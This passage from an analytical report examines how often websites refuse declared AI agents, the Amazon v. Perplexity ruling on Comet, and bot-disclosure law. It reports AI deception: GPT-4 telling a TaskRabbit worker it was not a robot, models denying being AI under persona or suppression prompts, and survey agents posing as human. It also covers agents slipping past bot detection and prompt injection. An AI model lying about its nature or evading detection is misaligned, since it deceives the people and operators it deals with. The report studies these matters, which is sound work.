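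How fast sellers learn depends partly on what sites let them see. A seller can tell that something went wrong when a site openly refuses a visit, but learns much less when the site only assigns a hidden score. Google and White Ops gave 3ve's operators very little to learn from while preparing the takedown. Detectors also have an advantage, because a seller has to keep hundreds of traits consistent and one contradiction can expose a visitor. But detectors can't treat every contradiction as proof of a bot, because real people's browsers contain them too. *FP-Inconsistent* flagged 3% of real users.

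The simplest way to make all those traits match is to use a real browser on the customer's own computer, where the address, fonts and browsing history are genuine. If detection mostly catches poor imitations, it may push customers toward agents that work this way, like the two that passed all nine sites. A site could still recognise such an agent by how it types.

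## What AI agents lose by declaring themselves

A developer has a reason to disguise an agent only if sites turn it away under its own name. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) provides the most direct measurement so far of how often that happens. Its system, PARALLAX, requests the same page under different names within a minute or two and compares the responses. In October 2026, about one in five popular sites refused a visitor that called itself ChatGPT-User but served it when it called itself Chrome. Most of these refusals seem to penalize visitors for using a well-known name they can't prove is theirs, rather than for honestly declaring themselves.

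### Sixteen identities on one connection

An agent usually differs from a person's browser in its name, software and network address, so a refusal alone doesn't show which difference caused it. In their main test, Chen and colleagues sent every request from one program over one campus connection, copied Chrome's encryption settings each time, and changed only the user-agent string, which names the software making the request. The sixteen identities included Chrome, Firefox, the crawlers of Google and Bing, crawlers that collect text for training AI models, the fetchers that open a page when somebody asks ChatGPT, Claude or Perplexity about it, and a research bot with an unfamiliar name. For one identity, they instead kept Chrome's name and asked for pages in Markdown, a plain text format.

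Pages also change by themselves, and servers sometimes fail. To measure this, the researchers visited each page as Chrome three times: before the other identities, after them, and at a random point in between. These visits differed only in timing, so any difference in their results was due to chance. The researchers counted a refusal only if all three Chrome visits had succeeded.

They started with the 10,000 most popular domains. After dropping those that didn't return a web page and merging duplicates, such as the 137 country domains of one search engine, they had 4,705 sites. They tried up to three pages on each site and counted it as refusing if it refused access to any of them.

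| Name the visitor gave | Sites refusing, campus line | Sites refusing, home line |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome (the extra visit) | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Firefox | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Unfamiliar research bot | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| Claude-User | 17.7% | 13.4% |
| Perplexity-User | 20.3% | 15.2% |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2% | 16.0% |
| Googlebot | 21.6% | 16.3% |
| GPTBot | 26.2% | 21.0% |
| ClaudeBot | 27.8% | 22.7% |

The two columns aren't directly comparable because the home figures come from a smaller sample and cover only front pages. On sites the researchers reached both ways, a home connection lowered the rates by three to four percentage points.

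When the researchers went back four to five days later, 98.6% of the refusals of AI names happened again. Sites don't seem to have been reacting to a single address that gave fifteen names in quick succession, because refusals didn't pile up towards the end of each round. Mismatches between a program's claimed name and its encryption settings don't explain the refusals either, since only 0.5% of sites refused a program that claimed to be Firefox while using Chrome's settings. If anything, the measured refusal rates are too low, because sites that failed to serve Chrome dropped out of the count, and the sites that dropped out before a second full round had refused AI names unusually often in the first.

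### What a false name would gain

Chen and colleagues call the access that an agent would regain by claiming to be Chrome the "spoofing dividend". They measure it on sites that serve a full Chrome browser but refuse a simpler program under an AI name, such as ChatGPT-User. Changing the program's name to Chrome eliminated 61% of these refusals on the campus line and 69% on the home line. The remaining sites still refused it, presumably because it doesn't run the code in their pages as a real browser would.

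An agent that drives a full browser has more to gain from hiding its identity, because only its declared name identifies it as an agent. In a subsample of about a thousand sites, 19.3% of those that served such a browser when it declared itself as Chrome refused it when it declared itself as ChatGPT-User. This is close to the earlier worked example, which assumed that sites served 80% of declared visits.

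A refusal also affects the agent's user, who may not know that it happened. Chen and colleagues had six language models answer questions about 38 refused pages, using whatever text the refusal contained. The models' answers differed materially from answers based on the real page in nearly every case, far more often than ordinary changes to the page could explain.

Sites sometimes serve a declared agent a different page instead of refusing it. This happened to ChatGPT-User on 4.6% of sites and to the unfamiliar bot on 2.9%, so most of the differences had little to do with AI. Some differences help the agent, since a few sites send known crawlers a finished page that a browser would have to assemble by running code. But one large news publisher, apparently Time, added a bank's sponsored text to the page it served to every bot with an AI name, and left it out for browsers and Googlebot. Chen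 and colleagues recommend that AI search services also fetch pages as a browser and flag any text that appears only in the version sent to their declared agent. URLScan hides its scanner for a similar reason.

### Where the refusals come from

Few of these refusals follow from a published rule. For fetchers that act on a user's request, 88% of the refusals came from sites whose robots.txt did not forbid them, so a developer who obeys the file would still run into most of the refusals. Of the sites that did forbid a fetcher, 62% served it anyway. An obedient fetcher therefore misses pages it could have had, but it loses them by obeying robots.txt, not by giving its true name.

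Cloudflare and Akamai, which deliver and protect other companies' websites, together handle traffic for 49% of the sites in the sample and accounted for 75% of the refusals. What an agent loses by declaring itself therefore depends heavily on their standard rules, and either company could change that across a large part of the web at once.

How much an agent loses by declaring itself also depends on its task. The on-demand fetchers were refused by 37% of travel sites and 29% of shopping sites, but by only 12% of sites about software. The travel figure comes from just 83 sites, but it suggests that an agent that books trips loses far more by declaring itself than one that looks up programming questions. Popular sites also refuse these fetchers more often. In a second sample, of sites ranked between 10,000 and a million, only 8% to 11% refused them, while about a fifth still refused training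 crawlers. An agent that books a table through a large platform would therefore probably be refused more often than one that uses a small restaurant's own site.

### Names that a visitor can't prove

The researchers' program called itself ChatGPT-User but connected from an address outside the ranges that OpenAI publishes, so a site that checked the address would have correctly treated it as an impostor.

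Chen and colleagues tested Anthropic's genuine fetcher on 326 pages, including 180 where sites had refused their imitation of Claude-User. The genuine fetcher used the same name but connected from an address that Anthropic has published. It retrieved 77% of the 180 pages, and sites blocked it on only 2%. It skipped another 14% because of robots.txt or another opt-out, and the rest ended in errors.

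That could make declaring an agent cheaper for a developer than disguising it. At the earlier 50 cents a visit, an agent refused as often as the false Claude-User would lose about 9 cents a visit by declaring itself. If 77% of those refusals disappeared, it would lose about 2 cents, compared with 7 cents for the cheap disguise when being caught costs $50. This estimate is rough because it mixes shares of sites with shares of pages. It also relies on one company's fetcher, which differed from the researchers' program in both software and address, so the address may not account for the whole drop in refusals.

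The results for the false Googlebot also suggest that sites were not punishing programs for admitting to be programs. Sites refused it about as often as they refused ChatGPT-User, although hardly any popular site wants to keep Google out. They were most likely refusing a visitor that used Google's name from an address that wasn't Google's. The unfamiliar research bot also declared itself a program and had no proof of its name, but it got into most of the sites that turned the false Googlebot away.

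This isn't true everywhere. Behind Akamai, 32% of sites refused even the unfamiliar bot, compared with 0.9% behind Cloudflare, so almost any admission of automation reduces an agent's access to sites that use Akamai. Some sites do single out AI as well. News sites refused training crawlers 28% of the time and the false Googlebot 18% of the time. A simple check for impostors wouldn't produce that gap.

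Chen and colleagues conclude that companies with published addresses lose little by declaring their agents, while everyone else loses a lot, including people who build agents from open-source tools. Their results support a narrower claim. An independent developer has no reason to call an agent ChatGPT-User, and sites would at first treat an agent with its own name more like the research bot. They might treat it worse later if they came to recognize its name, as they did GPTBot's.

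The penalty would fall hardest on well-known companies' agents that run on customers' own computers. If Claude for Chrome identified itself as Claude-User from someone's home, a site that checks addresses would see a well-known name coming from an address Anthropic has never published, as it did when the researchers visited.

### What developers tell websites

Widely used AI agents mostly don't announce themselves. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 of them as of 31 December 2025. For 21, it found no documentation that the agent tells people by default that it is an AI. The index also covers what agents tell websites. Seven published a stable name and a range of IP addresses that a site could check. Six resembled ordinary visitors because they used names like Chrome's and connected from household or local addresses. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests.

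Staufer and colleagues based these counts on documents and did not test the agents, so an agent with no documented disclosure may still disclose. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, the researchers gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. More than half the agents fit neither the group with published names nor the group that resembles Chrome. Thirteen of the 30 agents automate work inside businesses, and their makers generally leave it to the customer to tell people that they are dealing with an AI.

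The agents behind the totals differ in how openly they identify themselves. The AI Agent Index's *Comet* entry found no published user-agent string for Perplexity's browser. Its requests come from the user's home IP address, and outside accounts report that it sends the same user-agent string as Chrome. The AI Agent Index's *Browser Use* entry quotes the company's advertising, which calls its browsers "stealth by default". ChatGPT Agent is the only one that signs its requests, but the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry notes that they can also carry a generic user-agent string like Chrome's. A site that reads only that string could mistake the agent for an ordinary browser.

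Since then at least one large company has become more open. Google's *Changelog* records that in March 2026 the company added the name Google-Agent, for agents that run on its servers and act at a user's request, and published the addresses that go with it. In May it added instructions for checking signatures, because some of its agents had begun to sign requests. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* still describes signing as a trial, but ChatGPT Agent is no longer the only signer. Google made these changes while many sites were refusing AI names. If refusals simply led companies to hide their agents, we would expect the opposite.

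### Design or incentive

An agent that works in a user's browser sends that browser's name from that user's address by default. Comet is built on Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, so its developers would have had to add something to make it stand out. It could look much the same even if every site welcomed agents, so the two studies together don't show that agents look like Chrome because sites refuse them under their own names.

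Whether an agent declares itself seems to depend on where it runs. OpenAI signs the requests of ChatGPT Agent, which runs on OpenAI's servers. But as Wang and colleagues point out, it doesn't sign those of the agent in Atlas, its browser for customers' own computers. Google-Agent covers only agents on Google's servers, and Manus, which identifies itself to Cloudflare, also runs in the cloud. Browser Use's stealthy cloud service is an exception.

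Design could explain this pattern, because a company that runs a browser on its own servers has to configure it anyway and can easily add a name. Incentives could explain it equally well. A company can publish its servers' IP addresses, so its cloud agents can prove their identity and lose little by declaring it. It can't publish its customers' home IP addresses, so a local agent that declared itself would risk the refusals that the false Claude-User met. Either explanation would lead to cloud agents that declare themselves and local agents that look like Chrome, so the pattern isn't evidence for one over the other.

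Wang and colleagues saw a small example of the incentive when they tested agents against Cloudflare's free tools. While Claude for Chrome and Comet were working on the test site, servers belonging to Anthropic and Perplexity also sent requests under the names ClaudeBot and Perplexity-User. Cloudflare blocked those requests, but the agents themselves, running in ordinary browsers, finished their tasks. ChatGPT Agent declared itself and also finished, so declaring an agent didn't always mean losing access.

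Timing is another problem, because the Index describes agents at the end of 2025 and PARALLAX measured refusals ten months later. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) found that 107 of 1,875 sites using Cloudflare, or 5.7%, had switched on its option to block AI bots. By October 2026, 27% of the sites behind Cloudflare in PARALLAX's sample refused ChatGPT-User. The samples and methods differ, but refusal has probably spread. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) found that 24.8% of reputable news sites refused ClaudeBot when only the user-agent string changed. That is close to PARALLAX's figure for training crawlers on news sites, but neither earlier result shows how often sites would have refused an agent shopping or booking for a user in July 2025, when Comet came out. Comet's developers may have faced a much smaller penalty than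 the one PARALLAX found.

The case that bot detection leads agents to disguise themselves is stronger for some products than for others. Browser Use sells its ability to get past anti-bot systems, which would be worth nothing if sites didn't use them. Chen and colleagues also point to Perplexity's crawler, which, according to Cloudflare, began identifying itself as Chrome after being refused access. For Comet, the only evidence is a default setting that nobody changed. Any selection in these cases acts on products and their settings.

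Refusals by websites could still discourage developers from making their agents declare themselves, even if every developer originally left their agents undeclared by accident. Perplexity could make Comet add a name to its requests whenever the assistant takes over from the user. Going by PARALLAX's figures for Perplexity-User, Comet might then lose access to around 15% of popular sites, while competitors that kept Chrome's name would lose none. No company has published the results of trying this.

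The differences between kinds of site suggest one way to test whether refusals drive concealment. If they do, agents made for travel and shopping should hide their identity more often than agents made for reading software documentation, after controlling for where the agents run. Signatures would allow a cleaner test, because a local agent could use one to prove its identity from any address. If sites admitted signed local agents and developers still identified their agents as Chrome, something other than refusals would have to explain the concealment.

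## Amazon v. Perplexity and the law on undeclared agents

Amazon asked Perplexity to make Comet's assistant identify itself, and sued when Perplexity refused. The case led to the first US appeals court ruling on how anti-hacking law applies to an AI agent. For now, that ruling makes it legally safer to run an undeclared agent if it works the way Comet does.

### From a warning to a lawsuit

The dispute predates Comet. In November 2024 Amazon objected to a Perplexity feature called "Buy with Pro", which placed customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Amazon's lawyer wrote in a letter, *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), that Perplexity had agreed to stop and to keep AI agents out of the store until the companies settled terms.

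From July 2025, Comet's assistant could shop inside a customer's Amazon account under Chrome's user-agent string. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and stay on the public parts of the site. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* gives the next dates from Amazon's legal complaint. On 4 August Amazon complained to Perplexity's chief business officer, who Amazon says falsely replied that Comet was not "agentic". On 19 August Amazon blocked the assistant from customers' accounts. Amazon says that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got round the block. Amazon raised the matter with Perplexity's chief executive twice in September, sent Kaba's letter on 31 October and sued on 4 November.

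If Amazon's account of the update is right, Perplexity changed its software within a day of being blocked in order to get past the block. That is good evidence that blocking can lead to evasion. The block can't explain why Comet identified itself as Chrome, though, because it was already doing so. Chrome's name may have been a default at first, but by the end of August Perplexity was keeping it after Amazon had asked for a different one. If Perplexity kept it to make Amazon think a person was shopping, it was deceiving Amazon. The language model that picks the toaster was not deceiving Amazon, because the browser sends the name.

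Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, by a former Mozilla engineer, defends Perplexity's use of Chrome's name in its browser's user-agent string. Sites often switch off features for browsers they don't recognise, so new browsers imitate established ones. Vivaldi mostly uses Chrome's string, Brave often does something similar, and Chrome's own string contains the names Mozilla and Safari. This is a fair defence of the browser's default, but Amazon was asking Perplexity to mark the requests its assistant made. Perplexity could have done that and still used Chrome's name for ordinary browsing.

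### What each side wanted

Amazon's security argument concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or product photo that a language model may then follow as if they came from its user. Security researchers had shown that these attacks could make Comet give away private data. Kaba argued that Amazon can't manage this risk if it can't tell which visits come from Comet's assistant. He also objected that Perplexity's terms let it collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories. Perplexity replied that Comet stores login details only on the customer's device.

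Amazon also has to filter the assistant's ad views out of its advertisers' bills. Comet earns nothing from these views, so this isn't fraud like Methbot's. Amazon took in $17.7 billion in advertising revenue in the third quarter of 2025.

Perplexity, whose assistant ignores sponsored products, saw that revenue as Amazon's real motive. In a blog post quoted by Insurance Journal (2025), it accused large companies of using legal threats to "block innovation and make life worse for people." *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Perplexity argued in its appeal that Amazon was protecting its own AI tools from competition. On this view, an agent acts for its user, who is entitled to shop with any software they like.

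Both sides have a point about identification. Amazon can't investigate a hijacked assistant it can't see, but it could also use the identification to block a competitor. Kaba demanded in the letter that Comet identify its agent and that Perplexity "respect decisions Amazon makes regarding agentic activities". Amazon's terms already barred agents from customers' accounts, so Comet would probably have lost every purchase there if it had identified its agent. In the earlier inequality, a_h for buying on Amazon was close to zero.

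### The injunction that never took effect

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law from 1986, and on a similar California law. The federal act forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorization and obtaining information from it. It is a criminal law, but a victim can also sue after losing at least $5,000 in a year.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is under way. PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* (2026) quotes her finding that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon." She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which a company kept using Facebook with users' consent after Facebook had told it to stop. The appeals court held that the users' consent was not enough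 once Facebook had withdrawn its own. Amazon met the $5,000 requirement by counting the cost of the time its staff had spent detecting and blocking Comet.

The order would have kept Perplexity's agents out of the password-protected parts of Amazon and made the company destroy the customer data they had collected. Perplexity asked the judge to make Amazon post a $1 billion bond, based on Perplexity's market value, in case the injunction proved wrong, but she refused. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, soon paused the order, Weld reported on 17 March in *9th Circ. Pauses Ban On Perplexity Bot's Amazon Shopping* (2026). The injunction never took effect, according to *Who's Really at the Keyboard?* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026).

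In *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?*, the lawyer McCarthy (2026) called the order "a shockingly poor effort". He complained that the judge had not asked whether an agent is more like a browser or like a human assistant who has borrowed a password. He accepted that sites have a real interest in knowing when software is using customers' accounts, but thought courts should distinguish malicious automation from "disclosed, user-directed software". Comet's assistant was user-directed, but Perplexity had declined to disclose it.

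### Why the user is the one who enters

The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on 4 August 2026. Judge Milan Smith's opinion began by explaining which computers communicate with each other. The court found the clearest description in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which EFF, a digital-rights group, filed with Mozilla and others to inform the court as outsiders to the case. Comet runs on the customer's machine and fetches Amazon's pages like any other browser. The assistant sends screenshots of those pages to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions but never contact Amazon's servers.

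The court then considered whether Perplexity was using the assistant to enter Amazon's computers. The act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and the judges read "whoever" as a person or a company. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes their conclusion that, however advanced the assistant is, "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes." So the user enters Amazon's computers with the assistant's help, and Perplexity does not enter them merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

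The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. Amazon's reading could have made customers criminals for helping Perplexity gain access. The California law defines access more broadly, but it too covers only the person who accesses a computer or causes the access, so the California claim also failed.

*Power Ventures* did not settle the matter because, as the law firm Ropes & Gray explains, the court assumed that the company itself accessed Facebook's servers and focused on whether it was authorized to. *Meta v. BrandTotal* is closer to this case. There, a browser extension collected data that Facebook had already sent to the user's computer, and the court held that this did not count as accessing Facebook. Comet's assistant does more than that extension, since it clicks and buys, but Perplexity's servers likewise had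 no direct contact with Amazon's site.

At the hearing, Amazon's lawyer had argued that the customer can't be acting alone, because "everything stops" if you cut the connection between Perplexity and the customer's computer. *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* answers that Perplexity could put a smaller model on the customer's machine, and the assistant would then keep working without the connection. It also points out a difficulty for the court's view. If a company used browsers on its customers' machines to fetch pages nobody had asked for, the traffic would still come from the customers' computers, but most engineers would say the company was accessing the site. The path a request takes is easy to establish in court, but it only roughly indicates who decided to send it.

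The court also thought Amazon had shown little harm. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* reports that the judges found the claim that the assistant might miss the best price too abstract, and were not convinced by the security concerns. Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology."

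Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling had "degraded website owners' ability to set the terms" on which AI agents enter their sites, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on 10 September. The August ruling stands, and the case goes back to the district court.

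### The argument from research

The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, supported Perplexity mainly because Amazon's reading of the law would affect other people's software. *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) argues that a tool "stands in the user's shoes" when it collects, at the user's request, information the user is allowed to see. If a site could make that count as hacking by sending a letter, it could also use a letter to make hackers of the journalists and researchers who study it.

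The brief's examples include researchers who planned to have software apply for jobs and homes as invented people, to test whether websites discriminated by race or sex. Another is a browser extension that volunteers used to share the political ads Facebook showed them, until Meta threatened the New York University team behind it with legal action. In a survey, 167 researchers reported that more than 100 studies of the social network X had been redirected, stalled or cancelled, and over half of those interviewed said they feared a lawsuit.

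The discrimination test also shows why a general duty to declare bots could do harm. The test works only if the site treats the invented applicants as real, so requiring the software to identify itself would protect the sites that most need testing. But this is a better argument for a research exemption than for letting every shopping agent pass as Chrome. The brief is more convincing when it argues that a criminal hacking law is the wrong place to decide which bots must declare themselves. The News/Media Alliance (2026), a publishers' group, filed a brief supporting Amazon.

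### The claims that remain

The ruling is narrow. The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," and limited their holding to the meaning of "access" and the evidence before them. They left open the possibility that access by a more autonomous agent, or by one whose maker's servers contact the site directly, could count as access by the maker. They were also deciding only whether Amazon was likely to win, so new evidence could still change the result.

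*Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* quotes a claim in Amazon's complaint about the disguise itself, which is that Perplexity intended to defraud Amazon, partly by "hiding its agentic activity". The appeals court had no reason to decide this claim because the injunction didn't rest on it. But the claim also requires proof that Perplexity accessed Amazon's computers, so on the present evidence it will probably fail too.

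Amazon could try other claims. WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's newsletter, lists trespass to chattels (harmful interference with property, here Amazon's servers), tortious interference (such as inducing customers to break their contracts) and the ban on breaking digital locks that Google and Reddit invoked against scrapers. The court noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

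LinkedIn's dispute with the data company hiQ shows that a website can use a contract claim to stop a scraper. The Ninth Circuit ruled for hiQ, finding that scraping public pages was probably not hacking. But Ropes & Gray point out that the district court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by using fake profiles. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

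Amazon's terms bind its customers, but it is less clear that they bind Perplexity. In comments on McCarthy's second article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue those customers. Amazon could also close their accounts. Either action would penalize people who had no say in Comet's user-agent string. Perplexity, which chose the string, would suffer only if enough of them stopped using Comet.

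### Laws written for bots

Other laws do address bots or AI systems specifically. The US BOTS Act of 2016 forbids bypassing the controls that ticket sellers use to enforce posted purchase limits or keep queues in order. It applies to public events at venues that hold more than 200 people, and a violation doesn't require that anyone was misled. But only the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can enforce the act, so a ticket site has to persuade one of them to act. In the first cases, in 2021, three New York brokers agreed to penalties of about $31 million but had to pay only $3.7 million because they couldn't afford the rest.

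The BOTS Act prohibits getting around a ticket seller's controls, whether or not the bot lies. A bot that openly identified itself but got around a four-ticket limit would still violate the act. An AI agent that buys two tickets for its owner is a harder case. It stays within the limit, but it may be getting around a control the act covers if it solves a CAPTCHA that protects the queue. The act applies only to event tickets, not to retail goods or restaurant reservations.

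California's bot-disclosure law, in force since July 2019, comes closer to punishing concealment. It forbids using a bot online to mislead another person about its artificial identity, but only where the aim is to deceive that person about the content of the communication to encourage a sale or influence a vote. Clearly disclosing the bot removes the liability. The law's definition of "person" includes companies, so Amazon might qualify as the person misled. But Comet sends Amazon a genuine, paid order, and nothing in its content is false. The law also defines a bot as an account whose actions are all, or nearly all, automated. Most customers who use Comet presumably still do some of their shopping themselves, so their accounts may not meet that definition.

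Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required AI systems meant to interact directly with people to inform them they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The duty covers only interactions with "natural persons", not with companies or their servers. An agent that messages a hotel clerk to ask for a late checkout would probably have to disclose that it is an AI. The same agent could identify itself as Chrome when filling in the hotel's booking form without breaching this duty, because it would be interacting with a server rather than a person.

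Neither disclosure law therefore does much to help a website find out whether a visitor is software. General fraud law can help when someone uses a disguise to take money, as Zhukov's ten-year sentence for Methbot showed. But a shopping agent pays for its purchases, and Amazon's loss is the customer's attention to its ads.

### What being caught now costs

Before August 2026, a developer in Perplexity's position risked damages, an injunction and even criminal charges if it continued after a site told it to stop. In the western states, anti-hacking law now adds little to L, the loss from being caught, for a company whose agent works through the customer's own browser. Courts elsewhere in the United States can rule differently. Sites can still bring contract and tort claims, but nobody has yet won one against the maker of such an agent.

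The $500,000 hiQ judgment gives a rough idea of scale. Suppose a site refuses all declared agents, a disguised agent always gets in, and each purchase is worth 50 cents to the developer, as in the earlier example. Suppose also that the disguise costs nothing, because the browser sends Chrome's name anyway. A judgment of that size would cancel the gain from the first million purchases, and every purchase after that would be profit. A popular product could pass that number before a court reached a verdict. An injunction would hurt the developer more, because it would end the purchases. Amazon won one in March and lost it in August.

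The ruling also gives developers no legal benefit for disclosing an agent that runs on a customer's machine. The court's test depends on who accesses the site, and the answer is the same whether the assistant identifies itself as Comet or Chrome. If judges had adopted McCarthy's distinction and protected only agents that disclose themselves, developers would have gained some legal protection to offset the visits they lose by disclosing.

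The difference between cloud agents and those that run on the user's computer may matter more in the long run. Cooley warns that cloud agents, which don't go through the user's computer, carry more legal risk. A cautious developer therefore has a reason to move an agent onto customers' machines, where it will look like an ordinary browser by default. Since most agents that declare themselves run in the cloud, undeclared agents could become more common even if no developer set out to hide one.

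## Language models asked whether they are human

Comet identified itself to Amazon as Chrome without using its language model. But when a person asks an agent whether it is a bot, the model writes the answer, and it may lie without anyone telling it to.

The best-known example comes from a test of GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit checking the model for dangerous abilities, gave it a task that required getting past a CAPTCHA. GPT-4 wrote to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website where people hire help for odd jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The model answered that it wasn't, and that a vision impairment made the images hard for it to see. The worker then solved the CAPTCHA.

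The human testers set the task, pointed GPT-4 to TaskRabbit and operated the website for it, because it couldn't browse by itself. They also asked it to reason aloud, and in that reasoning it planned to hide that it was a robot and make up an excuse, which it came up with itself. GPT-4 therefore told the worker the opposite of what it was assuming, which counts as deception even on the stricter definitions. But this was a single conversation with a lot of human help, and the circumstances are out of date, since newer models can solve most CAPTCHAs themselves. GPT-4 wouldn't have needed a worker without the CAPTCHA, so in that sense the CAPTCHA was a cause of the lie. The episode isn't an example of selection, though, because nobody rewarded or copied the model for succeeding.

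### What models say when people ask

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has since measured how models answer this question in 7,000 test cases in text and 42,000 in speech (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026, *Disclosure by Design*). The tests used three kinds of system prompt. One made the model a helpful assistant, another gave it a human character ("You are a female called Jane"), and the third forbade it to say that it was an AI. Models often said they were AIs when acting as plain assistants, much less often when playing a human character, and almost never when the prompt forbade it.

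A model that stays in character under the "Jane" prompt will deny being an AI because Jane would, even though the prompt doesn't tell it to lie. Gausen and colleagues think a model can play a part without denying that it is an AI. Their proposed rule would let it answer yes to "Are you my girlfriend?" or "Are you a maths tutor?", since it can perform those roles, but not to "Are you a human?", because no AI system can make that true.

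People often don't ask so plainly. For *REALITYTEST* (2026), a larger benchmark from AISI, 784 people in 49 countries read scenarios such as a customer service chat or a possible scam. They then wrote or spoke what they would say next to find out whether they were dealing with an AI. They asked directly in only 31% of their replies. In others, they asked whether the other party was married, or suggested a video call. The researchers then put the direct questions to 17 text models and six speech models, each given a role such as a bank's customer service agent. The prompts for this comparison didn't mention disclosing that the model was an AI.

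The text models disclosed that they were AI between 8% and 92% of the time, and the speech models between 10% and 57%. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate, 92%, while its larger Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed 66% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4o disclosed 13% of the time and its later GPT-5.1 86%. All of Google's models were near the bottom. The benchmark counts only an unambiguous admission as disclosure, so a model that dodges the question scores the same as one that claims to have a human name, and these figures don't measure how often the models lied.

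The wording of the question accounted for 26% of the variation in text and 37% in speech, compared with 18% and 10% for the choice of model. The language people used accounted for 3% at most. A model with a fixed aim of passing for human should dodge the question however it is phrased, so this pattern suggests that most of the failures come from models slipping into the role they have been given.

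Instructions also had a large effect. A single line telling the model to suppress disclosure brought the disclosure rate below 30% for even the best performers. In a study of romance scams, three models told to keep up a human persona did not disclose being AI in any trial. When an operator gives such an instruction, the operator has chosen the concealment, but the model could have refused, so its developer shares some of the blame.

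Detection doesn't explain these answers. The person asking is a kind of detector, but in *REALITYTEST*'s main comparison the conversation ended with the model's reply, so an honest answer carried no penalty. Researchers could test the effect of a penalty by telling some models that the other party hangs up on bots and telling the rest nothing. If the first group disclosed less often, that would be evidence that models hide what they are in response to a penalty, though it wouldn't show that training had made them do so.

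### Agents that answer surveys

Social scientists pay people to fill in online surveys, and those people can now have an agent do it. The researchers want human answers, so they have as little use for a declared agent as an advertiser has for a declared bot. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) had nine combinations of model and browsing software each complete a survey about AI 40 times. They gave every agent an age and a sex and told it to identify as human.

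Near the end, the survey included a question about whether respondents had used AI tools to complete it, with a note that a truthful answer would not affect their pay. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered yes in 40% of its runs, Perplexity's Comet in 8% and Browser Use in 3%. The other six never did. In total, the answer was yes in about 20 of 360 runs.

Officially, an honest answer carried no penalty, so the risk of losing the fee is a poor explanation for the other 340 runs. The instruction to identify as human explains them better. The question also asked about using AI tools, and an agent playing a 45-year-old woman might answer no because that woman hasn't used any. But not all the models responded to the instruction in the same way. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o ran in the same browser extension, and GPT-4o never disclosed, so the difference probably comes from the models.

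The survey's other checks did better, except for Cloudflare, which raised no flags, but none caught every agent. reCAPTCHA v3 flagged Browser Use and Manus every time, and Comet and ChatGPT Agent were detected when they tried to paste text. The agents differed most from people in their free-text answers. A run with Gemini 2.5 Flash cost 4 cents, while human participants had earned £0.75 for the same survey, so anyone whose agent gets past the checks can profit. This gives survey cheats a reason to disguise their agents, which they can do with one line in a prompt.

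### What a tick in the box means

Someone will read and use the answer to a survey question, but it is less clear that anyone reads the tick beside "I am not a robot". This affects whether an agent that ticks the box is lying.

A click can be a statement. Someone who clicks "I agree" under a contract can't easily claim later to have said nothing. By the same reasoning, an agent that ticks an "I'm not a robot" box has made a false statement.

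A lie is normally an attempt to make somebody believe something, and no competent site treats a ticked "I'm not a robot" box as evidence that the visitor is human. A simple script can tick the box, so the site relies on what it measures in the background, such as mouse movements. The check would work in much the same way if the label read "Continue". On this view, ticking the box is a formality, and an agent deceives the site only by faking what the site measures.

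The "I" might also refer to the user. Someone who asks an agent to book a table for four isn't a robot, and secretaries fill in forms for their employers. The Ninth Circuit took a similar view when it held that Comet's user is the one who enters Amazon's site, though it was interpreting a hacking law and not a label. How well this reading works depends on what the site's operator wants to know. The tick is a true answer for a ticket seller who wants a real buyer behind each order, but a false one for an operator who wants to keep automated visits off the site's servers.

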